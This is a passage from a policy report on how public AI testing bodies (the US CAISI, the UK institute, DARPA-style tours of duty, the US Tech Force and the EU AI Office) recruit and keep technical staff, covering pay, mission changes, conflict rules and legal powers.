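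In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making American AI secure to deploy, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not mention AI systems escaping human control, the danger that worries many safety researchers most. The centre's daily work may have changed less than its stated priorities. The 2026 advert still includes research on whether AI systems pose cyber, biological or chemical risks, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that testing and research had continued much as before.

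In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then removed him after four days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time because it had refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder explanation from the Commerce Department, which said it had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

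Either version would alarm a researcher thinking of leaving a developer. Public bodies find it hardest to recruit people who have recently worked on frontier models, and Burns apparently lost the job because he was one of them. In the joining condition, someone removed after four days would lose all of E and get almost none of V.

The model access on offer seemed to be growing at about the same time. In May 2026 NIST announced that a new multi-agency task force would test leading models before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. But the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

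On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government their models up to 30 days before wider release. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, though it would continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A researcher who mainly wanted to see unreleased models might therefore now do better at another agency.

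The centre still published some reports during the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, came out on 8 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed later that month. These reports were apparently narrower than earlier ones. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to study them and publish where appropriate.

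A researcher at the centre could therefore still publish, but only on subjects the government wanted publicised. This is worth less to a researcher than ordinary freedom to publish, partly because it produces fewer papers. Readers who know that officials hold back some results will also trust the published ones less, which reduces the credit researchers get for them.

The complaints came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn American companies about unsafe Chinese models.

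Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted him. Fall's last weeks suggest that the job carried little influence. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, but Transformer found that the results made little difference to the decision. In July the White House also started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, and left the centre off the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

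In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own premises, where they would report to its science and cyber directors. A White House official cited by CNA said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. By 8 November the White House had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally, according to two former government officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

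Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true, with opposite effects on the mission's appeal to recruits. Irving joined the UK institute partly to work near policy, and a White House office would put researchers very close to it. But they would need some confidence that unwelcome findings would not be altered or muted.

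### What happened to the staff

Much less is known about the staff than about the directors. The Associated Press mentions "departures" from the centre but doesn't give a number or dates. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If the UK institute had about 100 staff, the US centre had at most about 33, or somewhat more if the comparison included the UK's policy and operations teams. A single estimate from July can't show whether the centre shrank after the publication halt.

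Some evidence suggests that the damage was limited, at least at first. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July, more than two years after he joined. He had stayed through a change of president, a new name, a new mission and the first month of the halt, though he could presumably have taken a job at a developer at any time. Transformer also wrote that the centre's technical talent is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Such people may care less about publishing and a safety mission than about having capable colleagues and unreleased models to test, or they may have been waiting to see whether the halt would last.

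The director's post is the clearest vacancy. In July the Commerce Department expected to name someone within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, 16 weeks after Fall resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. Good candidates may have refused the job because it had ended so badly for Burns, but the administration may also not have decided what it wanted the centre to do. The UK institute's experience suggests a director is usually easier to find than a research director.

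NIST's use of direct-hire authority doesn't show that fewer people applied to the centre after June, because the "severe shortage" that justifies the authority applies to whole occupations at NIST.

Current staff also seem to be nervous. The two former officials spoke to the Associated Press anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still at the centre. Working under that fear is a drawback separate from any loss of mission, and it affects even people who care a great deal about the mission.

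### Money, authority, politics and location

The two bodies differ in several ways that could explain why the UK institute is larger.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million |
| Staff, mid-2026 | Probably about 30 | About 100 |
| Highest usual technical pay | Just under $200,000 | £145,000 |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
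| Reports on American models | Paused in June 2026 | Continuing |
| Main location | Near Washington | London |

Money explains most of the difference in size, and the centre's budget was already small before its reports were halted. It got $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that it also got a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The UK's £66 million is nearly six times that. If each American researcher costs $250,000 a year with benefits, 100 of them would cost $25 million, so the centre could not have matched the UK institute's team even with enough applicants.

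Influence might explain the difference, but formal authority can't, because neither body can force a developer to do anything. The UK institute works closely with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and until September its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. The system cards that credit the UK institute with finding several weaknesses list none found by the US centre. That may reflect a smaller team or more secrecy rather than worse research, but a candidate who reads those cards will see only the UK institute credited.

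The centre's location is probably a disadvantage. Most of the leading American developers are in the San Francisco area, across the country from NIST's headquarters in Maryland, whereas the UK institute is in the same city as Google DeepMind. Irving's move home shows that a public body can lose a senior researcher because of distance. But the centre was just as far from California in 2024, so distance can't explain any change in its fortunes since then.

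Politics is much harder to separate from mission and publication as a reason for leaving. The same administration rewrote the mission, removed Burns and paused the reports, and anyone who resigned in the summer of 2026 could have been reacting to all three. Pay elsewhere was also rising as Anthropic's listing approached. Model access may have improved at the same time, which would hide some of the effect of losing the other attractions.

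The partial halt makes a comparison possible inside the centre, but the groups are too small for it to work. In July, researchers who tested Chinese models could still publish, while colleagues who tested American ones could not. Both groups had the same managers, pay and politics, so if far more of the second group left, the freedom to publish would be the likely reason. But if each group had 15 people and three of those who could publish left within a year, ten of the other 15 would have to leave before the difference passed the usual test of statistical significance. Staff may also have moved between the two kinds of work.

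The case is therefore no basis for valuing mission or publication, but it does show how quickly a government can withdraw them. Officials paused the reports about a week after the order was signed, and took four days to remove a director. Any estimate of V should allow for that risk, and candidates who have read the news from Washington will probably discount other governments' promises by the same amount.

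### The case for paying more

If officials can take away a job's other attractions this easily, a public body might do better to rely on salary. A pay rise keeps its value even if the mission changes or a report is kept secret. The field experiments also suggest that a raise would do little to attract unsuitable applicants while pay remains far below what developers offer.

Compensating staff for the loss of publication might be fairly cheap. At the median of 15% of pay from Sauermann and Roach's survey, someone who could earn $350,000 at a developer would value publishing at about $52,000 a year. Paying that to all 30 or so staff would cost roughly $1.6 million, about a tenth of this year's funding. But managers couldn't pay it to anyone already near the federal maximum, a limit the government left in place when it cut back the centre's independence and publications.

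Members of Congress have concentrated on the centre's budget. H.R. 9363, a bill sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million, the amount he and the Democrat Lori Trahan put in a draft of a broader AI bill. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that sum and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said instead that House rules didn't let the committee go above $20 million.

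Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the last budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. Doubling the centre's $10 million would add about half of 1% to NIST's total. OpenAI has also asked for the centre to get more money. Its endorsement is useful, but companies may like a tester with no power over them.

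How many researchers the centre could hire depends on the pay rules. The $20 million is only $5 million more than it has this year with its loan, enough for about 20 extra researchers at $250,000 each. With $100 million, it could employ 200 people for half the budget and spend the rest on computing and other costs, but it would have to find about 170 more people willing to accept federal pay. It could instead spend the same $50 million on 100 researchers at $500,000 each, slightly more than the roughly $460,000 Anthropic spends per employee before stock. Congress would first have to exempt these posts from the federal pay limit.

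Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that bringing in talented people for tours of duty "does require resources". He acknowledged that they could easily earn more in the private sector. At current salaries, a larger budget would pay for more posts, computers and support staff and make the work more attractive, but it would not narrow the pay gap.

Transformer argues that even funding at the UK's level might not give the centre the authority to do its job. Putting its role into law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish, and that stability might help it attract talent. The law would matter more to a researcher deciding whether to move to Washington if it also protected the right to publish. Neither a permanent centre nor a bigger budget would by itself have kept Burns in his job or kept the reports on American models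 public.

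## Tours of duty in government technical work

Several other US government agencies already offer the tours of duty that Kratsios wanted for the US centre in July 2026. They hire technical staff for fixed terms, and some get very good people for less than the market pays. But many of those recruits are engineers early in their careers or researchers who want their own budget, so the agencies' experience is only a rough guide to what would attract someone from a frontier developer.

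### What a fixed term adds

A fixed term can make it easier to return to industry, even though a permanent employee can also resign after two years. Someone who completes a two-year term doesn't have to explain why they left, as they might after quitting a permanent government job that soon. A company may also agree to hold a job open for two years, but is unlikely to do so for an indefinite absence. Both advantages lower R, the loss on return in the joining condition.

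A known end date also limits how much a recruit can lose. The yearly cost is nearly the same as in a long appointment, but a recruit who ends up disliking the work, or who loses the model access they came for, has risked much less.

The pay gap shrinks most when recruits' stock keeps vesting while they are in government. If a developer gives the mid-level researcher from the earlier example two years of unpaid leave on these terms, they forgo no equity instead of £1.2 million, and the draws need to be worth only £82,000 a year instead of £682,000. Doubling the public salary would reduce the £682,000 by only £110,000. But the developer has to agree to the arrangement, and the researcher keeps a stake in a company they are supposed to test.

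Higher pay afterwards could make up for the £264,000 the researcher gives up over the two years. If the experience raised a £260,000 salary by 10% for the next ten years, they would get £260,000 back. That raise is hypothetical, and two years away from large training runs might lower their later pay instead.

### DARPA

Experts and some members of Congress treat DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a model for innovation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Its programme managers pick a hard technical problem, design a programme around it and pay companies and universities to do the research. The managers come from industry, academia, defence and government and typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. In 2012 the agency had about 120 technical staff serving terms of three to five years. DARPA's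 *Alumni Outreach* describes the people who have left as "well-placed" but doesn't break down where they went.

Congress lets DARPA bypass most of the hiring rules that slow down other agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science*, its director can appoint up to 140 people outside the normal civil service process for four years, with a possible two-year extension. Their pay can reach one and a half times the Vice President's, far above the ceiling of just under $200,000 at the US centre. Until December 2024, only five DARPA posts could pay more than the Vice President earns. DARPA helped to create the internet, but apparently it couldn't recruit on its reputation alone. The law covers only defence bodies, so Congress would have to extend it before the US centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, could hire the same way.

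People leave tenured posts and thriving careers in industry to become managers at DARPA, despite a pay cut and no job security. In an account of its own culture, the agency says many came to pursue an idea they had championed for years without the time or money to work on it (DARPA, 2016). Most research topics come from the managers rather than the directors above them. The biologists Stern studied seemed to value the same freedom.

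An AI testing body can offer some of that freedom but far less money per person. CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager's account, puts the agency's yearly budget at about $3.5 billion. Divided among 140 people, that is $25 million each. The UK institute has about £660,000 for each member of its technical team, which has to cover their salary and computing.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, attribute the strength of the DARPA model to a flexible organisation and to managers' authority to design programmes and choose projects. Such an agency needs turnover because it gets new ideas mainly from new managers. New managers also have no loyalty to their predecessors' projects, so they find it easier to stop the weak ones. Several of DARPA's office directors say that people with a fixed end date, which the agency prints on their badges, also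 take more risks because they aren't protecting a career there.

The evidence for DARPA's fixed terms is mostly testimony from people who did well there, and there is no otherwise identical agency with permanent managers for comparison. One director said that about 30% of new recruits turn out to be "amazing" and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. Fixed terms remove the other 70% without the agency having to dismiss them, but they also remove the amazing ones within six years.

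### Digital services and loans of staff

The Obama administration created the US Digital Service in 2014 to repair failing government websites, and recruited engineers from technology companies for terms of at most four years. The Trump administration turned it into the US DOGE Service. An engineer who had joined to fix websites under one president could therefore be doing quite different work under the next, though the term limit restricted how long that could last.

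The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme places experienced technologists in agencies for a year. Its 2026 class has 17 fellows from technology companies, startups and other organisations, two of them at NIST, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. In February 2025 the government fired some fellows when it dismissed short-term and probationary workers, so recruits who commit to a fixed term may not be able to complete it.

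The US Digital Corps takes people at the start of their careers. Its 2024 cohort had 70 fellows, and in July 2026 the Corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

Exchange appointments suit academics best. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend a researcher to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The researcher keeps their university post, so they lose almost nothing by returning, as was the case for the Oxford professors at the UK institute. The scheme does not help people employed by AI developers.

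Congress has also tried letting companies lend staff to the government. According to the law's text on govinfo, a pilot scheme, apparently DARPA's, let companies assign employees to an agency but barred the companies from charging the government for their pay. The authority expired in September 2025. Such a loan removes the pay gap, but a testing body could hardly let OpenAI pay the person who tests Anthropic's models.

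Using these exceptions takes expertise. A 2026 federal job advert on USAJOBS sought a senior personnel specialist with "deep familiarity" with DARPA's hiring law, a private-sector pilot programme and the university exchange rules. A centre with about 30 staff is unlikely to have such a specialist and would depend on those in its parent department.

### The US Tech Force

The newest scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, announced in December 2025. OPM wanted about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*. The top of that range is slightly more than NIST can pay its best AI specialists, although most of the recruits are early in their careers. Many of them may therefore take no pay cut.

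OPM's director, Scott Kupor, asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "do good for the country" and advance their careers. Adding the career message was probably wise, because it worked much better than an appeal to public service alone in Linos's police experiment. By June 2026 Tech Force had 37 company partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but not Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The companies provide training, nominate their own staff for temporary service and help members find private-sector jobs afterwards. Most members apply through ordinary recruitment, but the experienced managers are mainly partner-company employees on unpaid leave.

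Finding Tech Force candidates was easier than getting them started in their jobs. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that by April OPM had sent agencies a pool of just over 700 vetted candidates. In May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work. The number who had started rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, half of the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

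Officials blamed the usual hiring procedures. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said onboarding new staff took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and the government temporarily put him on leave for it.

Even so, this is fast by federal standards. An earlier drive to hire AI specialists brought in about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. In the decade before the government closed the Presidential Management Fellows programme in 2025, half its finalists never got a federal job, partly because the process was so slow that some may have gone elsewhere. On the other hand, the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since President Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new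 batch of Tech Force partners*, so the 500 recruits replace about 3% of them.

The first Tech Force recruits will finish their terms in 2028, when they can apply to stay in government or leave for a company. So far, the scheme shows that two-year terms can attract hundreds of junior engineers, most of whom will modernise old computer systems. It tells us little about whether a researcher with several million dollars in unvested shares would join.

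### How many people a team of 100 has to hire

The arithmetic is the same as for the UK institute's plateau, but here the team stays at 100 and everyone serves a full term. The last column below gives the hires needed to keep 100 people fully at work if security clearance and training take up each recruit's first six months.

| Length of term | Hires a year | Average time already served | Hires a year if the first six months are lost |
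|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 1 year | 67 |
| 4 years | 25 | 2 years | 29 |
| 7 years | 14 | 3.5 years | 15 |

One of DARPA's office directors estimated the agency's turnover at 25% a year, which matches the table's figure for four-year terms. Its office directors spend much of their time hiring. If existing staff spend 100 hours searching for, interviewing and training each recruit, a group of 100 people on two-year terms would spend 5,000 hours a year on this work, or the time of about three full-time researchers, compared with less than one if terms lasted seven years.

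Security clearance takes an average federal recruit two to six months or more, according to LawAI, and foreign business ties can prolong it, so a six-month delay is realistic. That is a quarter of a two-year term. If the recruit waits for clearance before starting, the agency loses none of the term, but an AI developer has six months to make a better offer. Agencies can grant interim clearances that let people start sooner, but they use them unevenly.

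Short terms also use up willing candidates faster. Over ten years, a team of 100 needs 500 people if they serve two-year terms, and about 143 if they serve seven-year terms. Kratsios's plan has the same problem. If the US centre grew to the 200 people that a $100 million budget could support, two-year tours would require 100 hires a year at a body that now has about 30 staff.

Second tours would help, and LawAI suggests that for up to three years after finishing their term, Tech Force members should be able to take another federal job without competing against the public. A permanent core would reduce the need for new hires further. If all 100 team members stayed for two years, the team would need 50 hires a year, but if 40 of them stayed for seven years, it would need about 36.

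### What people take with them

DARPA regards some forgetting as useful, because a long-serving employee may cite an old failure as proof that something can't be done. That makes sense when the aim is to invent things, but a testing body has to compare this year's model with last year's, and it loses time whenever a new recruit repeats an attack that a former colleague already tried. DARPA's contractors also keep much of the technical knowledge when a programme manager leaves, whereas a body that does its own testing loses what a departing tester knew unless somebody has written it down.

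Some of what government testers learn belongs to the developers. A tester who has studied the safeguards of Google and Anthropic could join OpenAI soon afterwards. They may have promised to keep the details confidential, but they will still know which approaches failed. A developer that expects half of the testers to leave every year, some of them for its competitors, has good reason to share less. Short terms could therefore reduce the model access that attracts many recruits.

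### Moves to the developers

Some government officials move to AI developers. Dean Ball advised the White House on emerging technology for much of 2025, then worked at a think tank, and in June 2026 announced that he would lead a new "Strategic Futures" team at OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, went to Anthropic. In August, Beaty began listing such moves for the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

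The moves by Ball and Kelly are evidence that developers value government experience, although both are policy specialists rather than testers. A list of people who moved also can't show what share of officials did so. That demand for government experience helps public bodies recruit, but it also adds to the pressure on testers to please the companies.

Moving to a company doesn't prove that someone favoured it beforehand. A testing body could check for bias by comparing how many weaknesses its former staff had found in their future employers' models with how many their colleagues had found in the same models. With 50 departures a year, it would soon have enough cases to detect a large bias, though probably not a subtle one.

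### What the conflict rules cost a recruit

Governments limit conflicts of interest mainly through recusal (staying out of decisions in which one has an interest), divestment (selling the shares that create the conflict), and a waiting period between leaving government and joining a company. Each makes a short term in government less attractive.

Recusal works badly for people on leave from a developer. Someone who holds OpenAI shares and expects to return there shouldn't test OpenAI's models. Testing Anthropic's also poses a conflict, since OpenAI benefits from a damaging report on a competitor. That leaves almost nothing for them to do at a body that tests frontier models. Tech Force members are less exposed because fewer of them deal with developers, but they still have to follow the federal conflict rules. According to its website, Tech Force expects that members will keep their deferred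 shares, although their company may have to suspend some of the compensation while they serve. Ethics offices may therefore have to judge conflicts case by case, and LawAI warns that the answers could change as projects do. A candidate may not know in advance how much of the job they will be allowed to do.

Recruits can resolve a financial conflict of interest by selling their shares, but they give up any later gains, as Ian Hogarth did with his Anthropic stake. They can't sell unvested shares, and usually lose them by resigning. Vested shares can also be hard to sell just after a listing. Anthropic's staff could sell only a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so someone who left for a testing body that week would have remained a shareholder for months.

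A waiting period costs researchers more per year served when the term is short. Suppose the mid-level researcher has to wait six months after leaving before joining a developer, and earns nothing in the meantime. They lose £130,000 in salary and about £300,000 in equity. This adds £215,000 to the cost of each year served on a two-year term, which is more than the £132,000 salary gap, but only £61,000 on a seven-year term. Teaching or working for a nonprofit during the wait would reduce the loss. Continued government pay would also help, but six months at the institute's mid-level salary would cover only £55,000.

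American law generally lets former officials work for any company but restricts what they may do for it. They can never represent it before the government on a specific matter they handled in office, and senior officials can't lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule would much affect a researcher who goes back to training models. That keeps tours of duty attractive, but it also lets a government tester report on a company's model one month and join the company the next.

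Academics on loan avoid most of the burden of these three controls. They have no shares in a developer to sell and can return to a university, so a testing body could impose a strict waiting period without deterring them. Recruits from a developer would face all three, but they are more likely to know how the newest models were trained.

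## AI experts in the EU AI Office and in United Nations and other joint bodies

Unlike the schemes described so far, which each recruit for one government, the EU AI Office recruits from 27 countries. It hires under the same staff rules as the European Commission's lawyers and linguists, so it is the closest existing test of hiring AI researchers across borders. Since August 2026 it has also had the legal power to demand access to a developer's models, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre can offer. Other joint bodies avoid staff rules by borrowing experts part-time, which makes recruitment much easier but limits what the experts can do.

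### Contracts and pay in Brussels

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call from July, invites technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply for about 40 fixed-term posts as "contract agents" over 2027. The Commission wants specialists who can train large models, break safeguards or study loss of control, nearly the same people the UK institute wants. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. It can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the posts depend on the 2027 budget.

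Some staff join as temporary agents instead. The European Commission (2025) offered a legal team leader post for one to three years, extendable once by up to two. Existing officials and people who had passed an EU entrance competition had priority over other applicants. Recruits normally start on the lowest graduate grade. Managers can raise this by two grades, based partly on labour market conditions, and by three only in very exceptional cases. This gives them a little room to respond to a developer's offer, but they have nothing like the UK institute's technical allowance.

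*Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, December 2024) puts a legal or policy officer's salary at about €4,100 to €8,600 a month. Technology specialists belong to the same staff group, so they should be on the same pay scale. These figures appear to be basic salaries before deductions. Staff pay an EU tax but no national tax on this income, and the European Commission may give them an expatriation allowance.

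If EU tax and staff contributions take a quarter of the salary, which is only a guess, a specialist takes home roughly €3,100 to €6,450 (about £2,700 to £5,700) a month before allowances. Someone in the middle of level 5 at the UK institute takes home around £6,000 a month before pension contributions, so the most experienced specialists in Brussels take home only slightly less. The gap is wider for junior staff, since even the lowest technical salary at the UK institute leaves about £4,000 a month. The Commission is therefore least competitive for people early in their careers, who might otherwise find it easiest to accept public pay.

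### Who can apply and how long it takes

Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. These rules exclude Irish researchers who speak only English, as well as British and American researchers. Xander Davies, an American at the UK institute, would have been ineligible.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports that pressure to balance nationalities had also slowed hiring and narrowed the choice of candidates. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably an unspoken political wish rather than a rule. The Commission's 2025 notice encouraged applicants from 15 under-represented member states, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserved no posts for any nationality. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface thought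 the pool of European AI experts was already very small. Many had moved to the United States, or to European cities with more AI research than Brussels.

The AI Office's first call for technology specialists opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). The listed qualifications were a master's degree and at least one year's relevant experience. Candidates for contract posts register in a central EU database, and good matches may then have to pass a multiple-choice test and an interview. The test is part of the EU's general selection system for contract staff, whereas the UK institute gives applicants exercises such as coding.

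For the legal and policy posts, the Commission took applications until 15 January 2025 and expected people to start that spring. The 2026 call is slower. It opened in July for posts that the Commission will fill during 2027, so successful applicants will wait between six and 17 months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Mexican recruiters probably lost some candidates the same way.

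### Staff numbers against the plan

The Commission said in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took much longer to reach that number.

| | Total staff | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for June 2024 | More than 140 | |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | |
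| Plan for the end of 2025 | About 160 | |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 |
| If the 2027 budget allows | 183 | |

The figures for July 2026 come from a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fortune (2026) reported that the addition of 38 staff was already under way, but at that point the Commission had only proposed it.

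Most of the Office's staff do not test models. Its regulation and compliance team has 34 people, and the other four teams have 73 between them. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The UK institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer, so the EU's technical team is probably less than half as large.

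Members of the European Parliament have complained about staff numbers and pay. Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. They had 72 in July 2026 and would have 110 if all 38 proposed recruits joined. Michael McNamara, who helped to shape the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. In August 2026, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blamed slow recruitment largely on rigid EU pay.

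Money also limits the number of posts. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists €46.5 million in set-up funding for the Office, compared with £100 million for the UK institute. As with the US centre, a small team may reflect a small budget as much as a lack of willing researchers.

The Office has still attracted some strong people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. At least two people moved from the Office to the UK institute in 2025. That is a tiny number, but those two evidently preferred what London offered to the mission and legal role in Brussels.

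### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The Office took about two years to find its most senior scientist. By June 2024 it had filled all its leading positions except two, the scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Commission looked first among people already working for EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials could have the right credentials, and that other scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader. CSET's survey gives the second point some support, since AI graduates cared a great deal about having good colleagues.

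The internal search for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser failed. In October 2024 the Commission opened the post to outsiders, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. The Commission accepted applications from 15 November to 13 December and required EU citizenship, two EU languages and at least 15 years' professional experience. The experience rule alone excludes most of the people who built today's language models, because the field is young.

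Dozens of people applied to be the European Commission's lead scientific adviser on AI, but the post was still empty in May 2025, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission still had no adviser in December 2025, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse to head the AI Office's safety unit, a post that had been vacant for 18 months. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes his background as two decades of digital policy.

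The AI Office eventually appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor. He is a professor at Oxford who works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates his appointment to the start of enforcement, roughly 20 months after applications closed. Like several senior recruits in London, he came from a university and probably did not give up equity in an AI developer.

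The eligibility rules and the months spent on an internal search probably contributed more to the delay than the salary did. A notice reposted by RegImpact gave the basic salary as about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or roughly £142,000 to £158,000 a year. The UK institute usually pays at most £145,000, and it recruited Geoffrey Irving within its first year.

### What the Office can offer besides pay

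Legal power is the Office's biggest advantage over other public testers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers. The Office can first demand documents that show how a developer built and tested a model. If the documents are inadequate, or the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself and demand technical access, including to source code. It can then order changes to the model, restrict its sale or remove it from the European market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For Google's parent, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

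A legal right to model access should make that access more valuable to a recruit, especially one who stays for a long time. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that access ends for good, someone on a six-year contract can expect about 2.95 years of it, or 49% of the term. If the law reduced that risk to one in 20, they could expect about five years, or 84%. The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, but any large reduction in risk would weaken the case for very short terms.

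The Office's access to models may be less interesting in practice than it sounds, because the law treats an evaluation as a step in supervising a company, whereas the UK institute tests new models routinely. The Office's first formal demands, on 29 August 2026, were for information about safety, security and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. European market rules also give the Office the least leverage over a model that a company never sells in Europe. The EU relied on goodwill for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic offered to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

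The legal powers will also make the mission more attractive to some researchers. A tester in Brussels who finds a serious weakness can help force a company to fix it, while one in London has to persuade the company. But the work includes investigating breaches of the law and drafting procedures, which may not appeal to people who want to do research. The mission is also vulnerable to trade politics. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. A researcher might reasonably wonder whether commissioners would act on an awkward finding about an American model.

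AI Office staff probably have less freedom to publish than staff at the UK institute. None of the tasks in the 2026 call involves publishing research, and an investigation is likely to depend on trade secrets that a company was compelled to hand over. A published test result could also affect a fine or a court case, so lawyers would have to review it. The Office may still let staff publish general work on model testing, which would help anyone who plans to return to a university.

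The contracts already resemble tours of duty, although the initial one-year term puts most of the risk on the recruit. Someone who moves to Brussels from another country may not know for months whether they can stay for a second year. The six-year limit also creates a problem for the Office. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and any who stay on these contracts will have to leave in about 2030. The Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by then, according to a Pour Demain report that Christoph cites.

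### The EU's scientific panel

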